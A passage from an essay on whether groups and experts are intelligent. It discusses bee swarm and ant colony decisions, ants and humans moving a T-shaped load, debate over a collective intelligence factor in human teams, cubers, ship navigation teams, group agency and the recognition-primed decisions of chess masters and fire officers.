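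Each scout revisits her site several times, and her dance gets about 15 circuits shorter after each trip. This magnifies differences in quality between sites. A bee that starts with 90 circuits performs 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315, while one that starts with 30 performs only 30 + 15 = 45, so a first dance three times as long leads to a total seven times as large. Recruits then bring in more recruits, and because there are only so many uncommitted scouts, the poorer sites soon lose supporters faster than they gain them.

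A swarm prepares to fly once enough scouts, called a quorum, are together at one site. By then, nearly all the dances usually advertise one site, but the swarm doesn't need this agreement to leave. Seeley's team tested this on Appledore Island, off the coast of Maine, where there are so few trees that swarms had to use the team's nest boxes. Given two identical, excellent boxes, swarms routinely took off while scouts were still dancing for both. They began preparing to fly once 15 or more bees were at one of the boxes together. The team then put five good boxes side by side, so that scouts visiting the spot would spread out and take longer to form a crowd at any one box. The four swarms in this test took 442 minutes on average to leave, compared with 196 minutes when there was a single box. The team didn't know how scouts detect a quorum.

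Scouts that have sensed a quorum return to the cluster and make a high-pitched piping sound, which prompts the other bees to warm up their flight muscles. The warm-up usually takes an hour or more, and by then dancing for the other sites has usually died out. If a swarm takes off while its scouts are still divided, it can't fly away and has to settle and start deliberating again.

To test whether swarms choose well, the team offered them four 15-litre boxes and one 40-litre box. The swarms chose the large box in four of five trials, although the scouts never discovered it first. Swarms choosing at random would do that well in less than 1% of such sets of trials.

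Scouts also interrupt each other. A bee butts a dancer with her head and vibrates briefly, and after enough of these stop signals the dancer stops dancing. In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, Seeley (2011) and five colleagues gave two swarms a choice of two identical boxes, and marked visitors to one box with pink paint and visitors to the other with yellow. While the swarms were choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts that had visited the rival box and 24 from scouts that had visited their own. After the swarms had chosen, dancers received 185 from scouts of the rival box and 210 from scouts of their own, so by then the scouts were stopping dancers regardless of which box they had visited.

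The team's mathematical model suggests why it matters whom the scouts interrupt. If two sites are equally good and scouts rarely interrupt their rivals, the swarm gets stuck evenly split between them. If they interrupt rivals often enough, an even split becomes unstable. A site that gets slightly ahead has more scouts to interrupt the other side's, so its lead grows until the swarm has picked one. If one site is sufficiently better, the model swarm picks it. In some models of decisions in primate brains, groups of neurons similarly gather evidence for different options and inhibit each other until one group reaches a threshold.

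Bees inherit much of this procedure. When Seeley, Visscher and Passino varied the quorum in a computer model, a small quorum gave quick but often poor choices, and a large one gave slow but accurate choices. A quorum of 15 to 20 bees balanced speed and accuracy well, and real scouts wait for 10 to 20. The researchers conclude that natural selection tuned the process. A swarm inherits its method, as a desert ant does for getting home, but still has to work out which nearby hollow is best.

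### Colonies compared with single ants

These experiments show that swarms choose well, but not that a swarm can do anything a lone bee couldn't. Ants of the genus *Temnothorax* are better for comparing a group with an individual, because a worker on her own will also choose a nest and carry the brood to it. A colony chooses in much the same way as a swarm. A scout that likes a site leads one nestmate there, and the nestmate judges it for herself. Once enough ants have gathered at the site, they start carrying the rest of the colony over.

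One experiment tested whether ants choose consistently. Suppose nest A is better in one respect and nest B in another, and ants like them about equally. Adding a third nest that resembles B but is plainly worse shouldn't change anyone's preference between A and B, yet such decoys sway people and many other animals. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes a test on 26 colonies, which split about equally between the two good nests with or without a decoy. Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, gave the same kind of choice to both isolated ants and colonies. The decoy changed the isolated ants' preference between the two good nests but not the colonies'.

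Sasaki and Pratt also tested how many options ants can handle. They offered lone ants and colonies either two nests or eight, half of which were unsuitable. According to ASU News' *New research shows ants share decision-making to lessen 'information overload'*, colonies did equally well with two and with eight, but lone ants did much worse with eight. Science News reports that lone ants facing eight nests chose a good one only half the time, no better than chance. In a colony, each ant visited only one or two sites, so none had to remember more than she could manage.

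The time ants take to choose a nest suggests that colonies and lone ants choose differently. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, offered ants a good nest with a small entrance, a poor one with a large entrance, or both. Lone ants took longer when they had both, as one would expect if they were comparing them. Colonies were quicker with both nests than with one, as one would expect if support for each nest grew separately and the first to gain enough was chosen. Suppose that a colony is equally likely to need one hour or three to build up enough support for a nest. With one nest, it takes two hours on average. With two such nests gaining support independently, at least one has enough within an hour three times out of four, so the average falls to an hour and a half. However, the colonies weren't more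 accurate than lone ants in this experiment, choosing the poor nest in 18% of the two-nest trials, compared with 16% for lone ants.

A colony can make a comparison that none of its ants makes. The University of Bristol described tests in which ants could move to a poor nest nearby or a good one further away. Few ants went back and forth to compare the two, but 41% of those that visited the near nest first later switched to the far one, while only 3% switched the other way. If ants kept moving at those rates, about 93% would end up in the good nest, wherever they had started. Each ant needs only a standard for what is acceptable. The slower choices of the lone ants suggest that *Temnothorax* workers can compare nests, but a colony doesn't seem to depend on them doing so.

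The same rules can also mislead a colony. Sasaki et al. (2013), in *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, offered colonies and lone ants a choice between a dark nest, which these ants prefer, and a nest whose brightness the researchers could adjust. Colonies chose the darker nest more often than lone ants did when the two were nearly alike, but less often when they were very different. For the easiest choices, Yong (2013), in *Madness of Crowds*, reports that lone ants were correct 90% of the time and colonies 80%. A lone ant visits both nests and sees the difference. In a colony, recruiting amplifies small differences in quality, but it can also amplify a bad start. Many ants may happen to find the bright nest early and reach a quorum there before the others can gather support for the dark one.

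### A load that fits through the door only one way

House-hunting ants at least judge the nests they visit, but longhorn crazy ants can solve a problem that none of them seems to grasp even in part. These ants are about 2.5 mm long and carry large pieces of food home together. In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) gave them a T-shaped load to move through two narrow doorways, and gave people a larger version of the same puzzle. The load fits through only after a particular series of turns, and the obvious first move, pushing the long end through the door, is wrong. The ants' load smelled of food, and their nest lay beyond the second doorway. The people's load was on wheels, and they pulled it by handles that measured force.

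Larger groups of ants did much better. According to Giancotti, in *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, which quotes the paper at length, very few lone ants ever solved the puzzle. Groups of about seven solved it roughly half the time, and groups of about 80 always did, given enough tries. With people, the effect of numbers depended on whether they could talk. About 60% of people working alone solved it in fewer than 13 attempts. In some groups, the researchers banned speech and gestures and had everyone wear masks and glasses, so that people could communicate only by pulling, as the ants do. These groups succeeded only about 17% of the time. Groups that could talk succeeded about 75% of the time, but they spent a lot of time discussing, and the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* says they performed like their average member, not their best. People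 still beat ants on average, although the best ant groups did better than the worst human ones.

The explanation for the ants starts with a simple rule. An ant that has just taken hold of the load pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds, whichever way the load is moving, and then goes along with its current motion. In a small group, each new arrival can change the load's course, so it wanders and gets trapped in corners. In a large group, one newcomer makes little difference, so the load keeps going and slides along any wall it hits until it finds an opening, much as a person can get through a maze by keeping one hand on the wall. Dreyer and colleagues call this persistence a short-term memory, although no ant has to remember the direction. Simulated ants following the rule performed much like real ones.

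Other experiments on the same species support the importance of group size. In *Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size in ant collectives* (2025), two to four ants moved a hinged load erratically, and larger groups moved it in a more orderly way. The two parts of the rule can also help ants get a load past an obstacle. According to *Emergent oscillations assist obstacle negotiation during ant cooperative transport* (2021), a blocked load starts swinging from side to side because some ants pull towards the nest while others follow the motion, and the swings carry it around the edge. If every ant pulled towards the nest, the load would stay pressed against the obstacle.

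People fail for almost the opposite reason. Ofer Feinerman, one of the researchers, told Nautilus that each person "understands it and has different ideas" about which moves to make. People who can't discuss their ideas tend to go along with the move they think everyone else will choose, which is usually the obvious one. In this puzzle, the obvious move is usually wrong. Dreyer and colleagues compare this to groupthink. Ants have no plans to reconcile, so adding more of them does little harm.

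### What a group has that its members lack

Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence*, explain results like these by comparing the resources of groups and individuals. They list four kinds of resource: information from the senses, states (which include memories and locations), processes for transforming information, and possible actions. A group has all its members' resources and also the relations between its members. If each of ten scouts favours one of two nests, each scout has two possible states in that respect, but the group has 1,024 (2^10). Unlike a single scout, the group can be split seven to three in favour of a nest.

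Averaging more judgements also reduces error. If scouts' judgements of a nest vary around its true quality, and their errors are independent, the variance of the average of n judgements is the variance of a single judgement divided by n. The average of 25 scouts' judgements therefore has a typical error one fifth as large as a single scout's. Bees protect this independence by inspecting a site before they dance for it. People in the silent groups lost it when they tried to guess what the others would do.

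Golden shiners, small fish that prefer dark water, show how a group can have an ability that none of its members has. Each fish swims faster in brighter water and stays close to its neighbours. When one side of a shoal is in brighter water, the fish on that side swim faster and the shoal turns towards the dark, as a cart turns towards its slower wheels. In simulations, the shoal finds darker water even when each fish detects only the light where it is and cannot tell where it gets darker. Pilgrim and colleagues say that the shoal as a whole represents the light gradient, because its members sample the light at many points.

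The word "represents" may be too strong. A plank that is damp on one side bends because that side swells, but nobody thinks the plank represents a moisture gradient. There is more reason to say the shoal represents something, since its turning takes the fish somewhere they prefer to be. But the calculation would be the same if the fish had no preferences, so a group's extra states and processes aren't enough to show that it has a problem.

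Working in a group also has disadvantages. Members have to spend time and energy on signaling and coordinating their actions, and one animal can't directly use what another knows. A group does better than its members when its extra resources outweigh these disadvantages, as they did for the ants with the T but not for the silent people.

### Colony, members or neither

If intelligence requires representing the problem, then perhaps neither the colony nor its ants are intelligent. This conclusion depends on a demanding reading of "faculties", on which a power counts only if a representation of the goal guides its use. The behavior of the crazy ants seems to support the conclusion. Dreyer and colleagues assume that the ants follow the same rules whatever the shape of the obstacle. Someone who had worked out the T puzzle could presumably solve its mirror image immediately, but the ants, if that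 assumption is right, would have to slide along the walls again.

The verdict is less convincing for bees. A dancing scout conveys the direction and distance of a place out of sight, so she represents part of the problem, though not the choice among eleven sites. Crazy ants may also do more than follow the motion of the load. In *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing*, researchers filled a corridor with beads that ants could walk past but the load could not. The ants cleared the beads away and the load then went through, taking a median of 182.3 seconds, compared with 12.8 seconds in an empty corridor. An ant that removes a bead she could easily walk past is clearing an obstacle to the load, not to herself, although an inherited habit of clearing the ground around food might have the same result. A more general objection is that no single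 neuron in a person's head represents the Tower of Hanoi, so a lack of understanding in the parts can't show that the whole has none.

A more cautious view is that the members are slightly intelligent and the colony isn't. Faculties would then have to be powers of a single animal, such as a scout's eyesight or her memory for a route. *Individual versus collective cognition in social insects* (Feinerman and Korman, 2017) provides some support. A scout ant combines a nest's volume, door size and darkness into what seems to be a single grade. The colony only polls its scouts, and on this view that doesn't make it intelligent, just as voters' good choices don't make a ballot box intelligent. Individual knowledge also helps ants carry loads in groups. Feinerman told CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, that single ants' knowledge of the way frees groups from dead ends.

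But if only the ants are intelligent, it is hard to say who solved the T puzzle, since very few ants could do it alone and 80 together always did. Nor does a group's ability simply follow from its members' ability. People are far better than ants at the puzzle, yet they did worse when put in silent groups. The comparison with a ballot box also understates what a swarm does, because the bees find the candidate sites and go back to check them, as well as choosing between them. The definition is functional, so anyone who restricts faculties to single bodies needs a reason other than habit.

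The remaining verdict, that the colony is intelligent, requires defining a faculty as any ability of a whole system that functions as memory, perception or reasoning, whatever the system's parts are like. Burnell and colleagues define faculties in roughly this way for AI systems. By this definition, a group of crazy ants has a memory for direction, and a *Temnothorax* colony can tell good nests from bad ones among more options than any one of its ants can handle.

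A colony can even partly meet the stricter requirement that a faculty should serve different ends as goals change. Honeybees dance for both food and nest sites, and they use stop signals differently in each case. A forager that has been attacked at a food source directs the signals mainly at bees visiting the same source. A scout choosing a home directs them at supporters of rival sites, but once the choice is made, scouts direct them at everyone. These ends are few, and the bees inherit their ways of serving them, so the swarm is more like a wasp with a good memory for burrows than like a person.

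A swarm can also more plausibly be said to have a problem of its own than an evolving population can, because its members largely succeed or fail together. James Marshall, a computer scientist who worked on the stop-signal study, told Inside Science that in such groups the interests of the individuals and the group are the same. A swarm without a home is in trouble as a whole, and the scouts' work helps it find one.

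For house-hunting, the view that the colony is intelligent fits the evidence best, provided that "find" includes finding an answer by an inherited method. This view is weaker for the T puzzle, where the ants follow the same rules whatever the puzzle. It also implies that a colony can be less intelligent than one of its own ants at some tasks, as *Temnothorax* colonies were when choosing between a dark nest and a brightly lit one.

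## Human teams and communities

Human teams are harder to judge than ant colonies in one way, because their members are intelligent and that intelligence may explain everything the team achieves. If it does, calling the team intelligent adds nothing to what we already knew about its members.

### One score for a whole group

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the statistical factor that reflects this tendency *g*. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for a similar factor in groups. In their first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours, brainstorming, solving visual pattern puzzles, making moral judgements, planning a shopping trip and typing out a text. Each person also took an intelligence test alone, and each group finished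 by playing draughts against a computer.

Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. The average correlation between tasks was 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying scores that capture as much of the variation in performance as possible. The first factor, which they called *c* for collective intelligence, accounted for 43% of the variation, and the second for 18%. In tests of individuals, the first factor usually accounts for 30–50%.

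The figure of 43% is less impressive than it sounds because it mostly reflects the modest average correlation between tasks. Even if the five tasks were uncorrelated, the first factor would account for 20% of the variation, because each task contributes a fifth. If every pair of tasks had the same correlation *r*, the first factor would account for (1 + 4*r*)/5. At the average correlation of 0.28, that is about 42%. When the researchers used a method that considers only the variation that tasks share, the first factor accounted for 31%.

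The factor was also much more closely related to some tasks than to others. A group's *c* score correlated at 0.86 with its result on the pattern puzzles and at 0.80 with its typing, but at only 0.42 with its moral reasoning and 0.38 with its brainstorming. The typing result is awkward for the proposed definition. Three people have to work out how to divide up the text, but most of what follows is copying, which is carrying out a solution rather than finding one. Woolley and colleagues defined collective intelligence more broadly, as a group's general ability to perform a wide variety of tasks, which can include tasks that are not problems.

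Their most surprising result was how little members' own test scores mattered. A group's *c* score correlated at 0.52 with its performance at draughts, while its members' average intelligence score correlated at only 0.18. A second study, of 152 groups with two to five members, used an architectural design task instead of draughts. When 63 people did this task alone, their intelligence scores predicted how well they did (0.33). When groups did it, *c* predicted the result, but members' average intelligence score did not reliably do so (0.18). Across both studies, *c* correlated at 0.15 with members' average score and 0.19 with the highest individual score in the group.

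Other differences between groups predicted *c* better. Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes (0.26), and lower if a few people did most of the talking (−0.41). Groups with more women also did better (0.23), largely because women scored higher on the photograph test. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict *c*.

*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) later pooled 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found strong support for a general factor. How the members worked together best predicted *c*, followed by their individual skill and then the group's make-up. So even the researchers who proposed the factor now give members' ability a substantial role.

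### Is the factor just the members' ability?

Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed data from six samples and concluded that there was not enough evidence for a general factor. One objection was that the factor was only weakly related to some of the tasks. Another was that members' own ability and effort could produce the correlations between tasks. If one member of some groups doesn't try, those groups will do worse at every task, so scores on different tasks will be correlated even if groups have no general ability of their own. In the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017), Credé said that several things affect a team's performance, including leadership and communication, and that no single factor can predict it.

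Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the critics had misinterpreted the weak correlations and that the data didn't support the explanation based on ability and effort. They agreed that researchers needed better measures. But researchers can learn only a limited amount from reanalyzing and debating the same data, and the results of new experiments depended heavily on who ran them.

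Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, reviewed 19 samples of groups. Woolley and her collaborators reproduced the factor in all of their attempts, but every independent attempt failed at least in part. In the studies that tested it, *c* predicted performance on a separate task with an average correlation of 0.26, against 0.06 for members' average IQ. However, earlier reviews of a much larger literature had put the correlation between members' IQ and group performance at 0.28. About 80% of the studies were also too small to detect effects of this size reliably. The pooled analysis by Riedl and colleagues doesn't resolve the question because it included only the team's own studies, as Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) point out in *High-performing teams*.

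The psychologists Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta argued most directly that *c* is just the members' own intelligence. In three studies with 106 groups in all, they found that members' average IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups' scores. Their groups did show a general factor, but they thought *g* was enough to explain it.

A more recent experiment suggests that part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. In *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025) gave 105 pairs of students problems with a single right answer, such as pattern puzzles and trick questions about numbers. The members' individual scores correlated at 0.65 with the pair's collective intelligence, compared with 0.15 in the 2010 paper. Social sensitivity still helped, but equal turn-taking did not. In the pairs that improved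 most by working together, one partner tended to talk more, perhaps because the one who knew the answer took the lead. However, pairs may need less coordination than larger groups, so the experiment can't show that the tasks alone explain the different results.

Members' ability can also raise a group's score without any teamwork. Rowe and colleagues' 2021 review describes an experiment by Michal Kosinski and others in which people took an intelligence test alone. The researchers then combined their answers by taking the most common one for each question. Individuals averaged an IQ of 122, and groups of twelve scored the equivalent of 145. Independent errors tend to cancel out, as they do among scout bees. If three people each independently have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, a majority of them will be right about 78% of the time. It would be odd to credit a group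 of twelve with a shared mind, since its members never worked together.

Woolley's side has most recently looked for separate abilities within the general factor. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) reanalysed the 22 pooled studies and found that a model with collective memory, attention and reasoning fitted the data best, especially in established groups. These sound like the faculties in the proposed definition, but factor analysis shows only which scores rise and fall together. A group may remember a list well because its members divided it up sensibly or because one of them has an excellent memory, and we can't always tell which from the scores alone.

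So there is good evidence that performance across these tasks is correlated, but not that groups have a general ability independent of their members'. The proposed definition doesn't require such an ability, because a team could solve problems that none of its members could solve alone even if members' IQ explained most of the difference between good and bad teams. In the same way, a choir needs several singers to produce a chord, even if differences between choirs come almost entirely from how well their members sing.

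### How cubers got faster

In these experiments, strangers spend a few hours together, but competitive solvers of the Rubik's Cube have been improving their solutions for decades, mostly without working in teams. The cube has about 43 billion billion arrangements, and any of them can be solved in at most 20 turns. Finding those turns is hard because a solver who looks one turn ahead learns almost nothing about whether that turn leads towards the solution.

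Solvers get round this by memorising fixed sequences of turns, which they call algorithms, each for use when they recognise a particular pattern. Krakauer, Kardeş and Grochow report in *Universality in Collective Intelligence on the Rubik's Cube* (2025) that the full version of the most popular method requires about a hundred of these. Several hundred are in common use among solvers, and their websites list thousands. Each competitor still has to practise until she can spot a pattern and carry out the right turns almost at once.

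The researchers model a solver whose turns each bring the cube one step closer to the solution with probability *p*, and otherwise take it one step further away. Each turn then gains 2*p* − 1 steps on average, so a cube 20 steps from the solution takes about 20/(2*p* − 1) turns. A solver with *p* = 0.6 needs about 100 turns, one with *p* = 0.75 needs about 40, and one who never makes a wrong turn needs 20. Solvers who learn algorithms have a higher *p*, because the algorithms act as shortcuts through the cube's arrangements.

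Krakauer and colleagues then looked at up to 19 years of record-breaking times for cubes with three to seven squares along each edge. They found that all five sizes followed the same curve after adjusting for starting times. They say that times halved about every ten years, although the rate in their fitted formula implies about seven. Record times for the standard cube are now approaching three to four seconds. Competitors have also learned to use fewer turns. Computers had shown by 2010 that 20 turns are always enough, and the best competitors first matched that number in official competitions around 2015.

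In the model, one number sets how quickly solvers improve and another sets how long *p* takes to reach its fastest rate of improvement. The first was the same for every cube, but the second was larger for bigger cubes. Krakauer and colleagues interpret the first as skill in carrying out known algorithms and the second as the time the community needs to build up enough of them. This is plausible, but the two can't be separated directly using competition times. Manufacturers have also made cubes that turn more smoothly, which would make solvers faster even if they had learned nothing.

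Blindfold solving gives some further evidence that sharing methods matters. Competitors study the cube, memorise it by placing images along an imagined route, and solve it without looking. For the first eight years, their times on all three sizes of cube improved faster than those of sighted solvers. After that, both groups improved at the same rate. The researchers suggest that the community was developing and sharing better memory techniques during those eight years.

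Someone who discovers a shorter sequence improves the solution, and so does someone who times two known sequences and keeps the faster one. A competitor who practises a sequence until it takes half the time has improved her performance, though perhaps not the solution itself. All of these people meet the strict reading of "improve", and explaining what they did does not require treating the community as an extra solver.

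Pilgrim and colleagues count cultural learning like this as a form of collective intelligence, and no single cuber could have developed all the algorithms. But the community has a weaker claim than a bee swarm to having a problem of its own, because cubers compete with each other. If all the others quit, the one who remained would still want to solve her cube faster. The community is better described as a place where many people find solutions and pass them on.

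### Finding a ship's position

A ship's crew shares a problem, since everyone aboard is in danger if the ship runs aground. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins describes his study of how a navigation team on a US Navy helicopter carrier worked out the ship's position. Near land, a sailor on each side of the ship looks at landmarks through a telescopic sight and reads their compass bearings. Another sailor writes the bearings in a log, and a plotter draws a line on the chart from each landmark. With perfect measurements, three lines would cross at the ship's position, but in practice they usually form a small triangle.

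The sailors who sight the landmarks don't need to know where the ship is, and the plotter doesn't need to see the landmarks. No one has to do trigonometry, because drawing lines on an accurate chart gives the same result. Hutchins argued that one has to study the people and their instruments together to understand how the team computes a position.

One could still object that the plotter finds the position, since he sees where the lines cross, and that everyone else supplies him with information. The method also already existed in naval procedure and in the chart, so the team is finding a new answer by an inherited method, much as a desert ant does when it heads home.

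This objection is weaker against an incident that occurred while Hutchins was aboard. The ship's gyrocompass failed as it was entering harbour, so the sailors could measure the bearings of landmarks only relative to the direction the ship was pointing. To get a true bearing, the team had to add four numbers: the relative bearing, the ship's heading by magnetic compass, a correction for the ship's own magnetism, and a correction for the difference between magnetic and true north. If these were 40, 100, 2 and 14 degrees, the true bearing would be 156 degrees.

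Doing this separately for three landmarks takes nine additions. But if the ship holds its course, the last three numbers are the same each time. Someone who adds them up once, to get 116, needs only one more addition for each landmark, or five in all. The team didn't begin with a plan like this. The plotter and the man recording the bearings tried adding the numbers in different orders, made mistakes and passed partial sums back and forth. After a few dozen bearings they had settled into a stable, more efficient way of sharing the work. According to Hutchins, they reached it largely by adjusting to each other, and were using it before anyone on the team had recognised it.

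If he is right, this is a strong case of a team finding a solution that no member found. It resembles the *Temnothorax* colony that ends up in the better nest although few of its ants compare the two. Unlike the ants, the sailors understood the problem, and each was deliberately trying to get the sums right. They had separate parts of the solution, and the efficient arrangement came from how those parts fitted together.

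### Can a group be an agent?

Hutchins credited the discovery to the team, but some philosophers would say that this is just a convenient way of talking about several sailors. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue instead that some groups are agents in their own right, with beliefs and goals that they act on. In their view, what a group believes depends entirely on its members and how they are organised, but not in a simple way.

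Suppose three trustees of a school have to decide whether to build a sports hall. They agree that they should build it if the school needs one and can afford it, and not otherwise. They then vote as follows.

| | Does the school need it? | Can the school afford it? | Should they build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

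Each trustee's views are consistent, but by majority vote the trustees reach the inconsistent judgements that the school needs the hall, can afford it, and shouldn't build it. List and Pettit proved that no rule, majority voting included, can guarantee consistent group judgements if it accepts every consistent combination of individual views, gives all members an equal say, and decides every question in the same way, using only the members' views on that question.

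A board that wants to be consistent therefore can't follow the majority on every question. If it votes only on the first two questions and accepts what follows, for example, it will decide to build a hall that two of its three members oppose. List and Pettit conclude that we can't infer a group's judgement on a question from its members' judgements on that question. Someone predicting what the board will do next year is better off asking what follows from its past decisions than what most trustees privately think.

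Critics reply that the three trustees are the only agents involved. Anthony Quinton argued in the 1970s that when we say a group believes or wants something, we are speaking indirectly about its members. On this view, "the board judged that the school should build a hall" means that the trustees agreed to a procedure and accepted its result. More recently, Kirk Ludwig has argued that we can explain what groups do in terms of individuals who each intend to play a part in a joint action. If so, the trustees' odd result shows that people can bind themselves to decisions they dislike, as they also do when they sign contracts.

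The critics are right that the voting example doesn't prove that the board has a mind. But their translation has to include the procedure and the earlier votes as well as what each trustee thinks about the hall, and with these included it describes how the group as a whole reaches its judgements. The two sides then agree about nearly everything that happened, and disagree mainly about whether this kind of organisation is enough for agency.

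The proposed definition doesn't settle this, because it doesn't specify who or what applies the faculties. As with ant colonies, nothing in it excludes a group, but it doesn't require a group mind either. "They found a solution" can be true of several people together, just as "they carried the piano upstairs" can be when none of them could have lifted it alone. This plural reading seems to be enough for the two men adding up bearings. They applied their own memory and reasoning to a shared problem, and together they found a better way to solve it.

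The case for treating the group itself as intelligent is stronger when its members change but its problem and methods stay the same. Over the years a navy replaces every sailor on a ship, but the team still has to find the ship's position, and it still has its charts, logs and division of labour. A school board can work on a problem for ten years, by which time all its original members have left. Someone who thinks only individuals are intelligent can accurately describe such work as done by a series of people, each taking over a half-finished problem from the last, but then it is harder to say which of them found the solution.

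## Skilled practitioners

The people who are best in difficult situations often do little that looks like problem solving. A chess master glances at the board and sees a good move, and a fire officer steps out of the car and starts giving orders. If they already know what to do, strictly speaking they have no problem to solve, so the proposed definition seems to imply that experts use less intelligence as they get better.

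### What a chess master sees

In a study published in 1946, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how masters and weaker players choose their moves. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, report that he found masters considered about as many moves as weaker players, or perhaps fewer, and looked about as far ahead. But masters mostly considered good moves, while weaker players spent a lot of time working out the consequences of bad ones.

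De Groot also showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. His masters typically placed 23 or 24 pieces out of 25 correctly. Chase and Simon repeated the test with a master, a strong club player and a beginner, using some positions from published games and others made by scattering the pieces at random. When the real positions had about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly after one look, the club player eight and the beginner four. On the random boards, playing strength made no difference, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

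The master's advantage therefore came from knowing chess positions, not from a better memory in general. Chase and Simon assumed that short-term memory holds only about five items, so a master who remembers 20 pieces must be remembering them in groups of four or five, which they called chunks. To find the boundaries between chunks, they timed the players and assumed that a pause of more than two seconds meant a player was moving to the next chunk. These chunks seem to be general patterns, not memories of particular games. In a further test, the master recognised four of nine games within a second, but he remembered those positions barely better than the others (83% against 79%).

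The main result has held up, although the study tested only three players and later experiments found that strong players usually keep a small advantage even on random boards. The result suggests how a master comes to consider good moves first. Chase and Simon thought that years of practice replace slow reasoning with fast perception, so that masters who say they "see" the right move are describing the experience accurately.

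Masters still look ahead. Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, discusses a comparison of top grandmasters' games at about three minutes a move with their games at less than thirty seconds a move. The researchers defined a blunder as a move that a computer rated at least a pawn and a half worse than its own choice. Blunders rose from 5.02 to 6.85 per thousand moves in the faster games, or about one extra blunder per player in every 14 games of 40 moves. The researchers called the loss substantial. Gobet thought it small for a sixfold cut in time and took it as support for the importance of recognition, though he also pointed out that games between masters are often decided by errors too small for this measure to detect. In his view, recognition also works during the search. A player who imagines a position three moves ahead recognises patterns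 there that bring the next move to mind.

### A rescue from a highway sign

Fire officers often have even less time to think. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 American officers, who averaged 23 years' experience, about difficult incidents they had handled. The researchers identified 156 points at which an officer could have acted differently. The officers took less than a minute at 78% of these points and compared options side by side at only 18. At 127, they recognised the situation as typical and did the typical thing without considering alternatives. According to an account published by the USDA Forest Service, the officers told the researchers that they never made decisions and simply followed procedures.

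Yet Klein and his co-authors could not find any procedure that a novice could have followed safely. Anyone can learn the rule that firefighters should leave a building when the roof is about to collapse, but it is hard to tell when a collapse is near.

In the team's model of recognition-primed decisions, an officer matches the situation to a prototype, a general pattern formed from many earlier cases. The prototype suggests what to aim for, which signs to watch and what should happen next, and it brings actions to mind, the most typical one first. If there is time, he imagines carrying out that action, then goes ahead with it, adjusts it, or drops it and considers the next one. Gary Klein's *Recognition-Primed Decision Model* states the model's central claim, that the first option people think of can be a plausible one because of their experience.

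One incident was a rescue on a winter night in 1985. A woman had come off a highway overpass and was lying semi-conscious and face down across the metal supports of a road sign. Two firefighters had climbed out and were holding her arms and legs when their lieutenant had to decide how to secure her.

The standard equipment was a Kingsley harness, which fastens at the front. The lieutenant imagined turning her over to put it on and realised that this would endanger both her and his crew. Attaching it from behind would have strained her back, as tests the next day confirmed. He then thought of a Howd strap, but it had the same drawbacks, and he found no other way to use it that was simple enough to explain to the crew. Finally he remembered the ladder belt, which firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders. It has one buckle and goes on easily from behind, and the crew could tie it to a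 rope. He had gone through all four options in less than a minute.

The belt turned out to be a poor choice. It was made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, so the woman slid through it and fell into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The lieutenant realised afterwards that he could have tied a rope around her wrists. He hadn't thought of it because firefighters no longer regarded rope as a main rescue tool.

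The proposed definition easily covers this case. The usual method would not work, so the lieutenant had a problem even in the strict sense. He searched for a solution by testing options in his imagination, and found one, though not a good one. The 127 decisions in which the officer recognised a typical situation are harder to classify. The officers were interviewed after the event, sometimes years later, so some of these decisions may have involved more thought than they remembered. The researchers often had to infer what the alternatives had been, and they did not formally check whether two people would classify a decision the same way. Still, it would be surprising if officers with 23 years' experience had to work out every order they gave.

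### Recognising an answer and finding one

At a fire in a chemical plant, another officer had his crew first spray water on nearby storage tanks, to stop them from exploding, and then shut off the water and smother the fire with foam. A novice might have used both at once, and the water would have diluted the foam. Suppose the officer already knew this sequence and simply recognised that it suited the fire. On the strict reading of "find", he only carried out a solution, like the child who copies the Tower of Hanoi moves. He would therefore not have used intelligence under the definition, even though most people would say he handled the fire very intelligently.

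Counting recognition of the right answer as a way of finding it would let the definition cover the officer, but it would also make every fluent habit an exercise of intelligence. A woman who types her password every morning also recognises a situation and produces the right response, as does anyone who ties a shoelace.

One could instead say that the officer used his intelligence years ago, while learning his trade. The AI researcher François Chollet similarly separates skill from the efficiency with which someone acquires it. This view explains why we admire experts for what they once had to learn. But it also implies that a novice struggling to remember whether to use water or foam is using intelligence on the fire, while the officer who puts it out is not.

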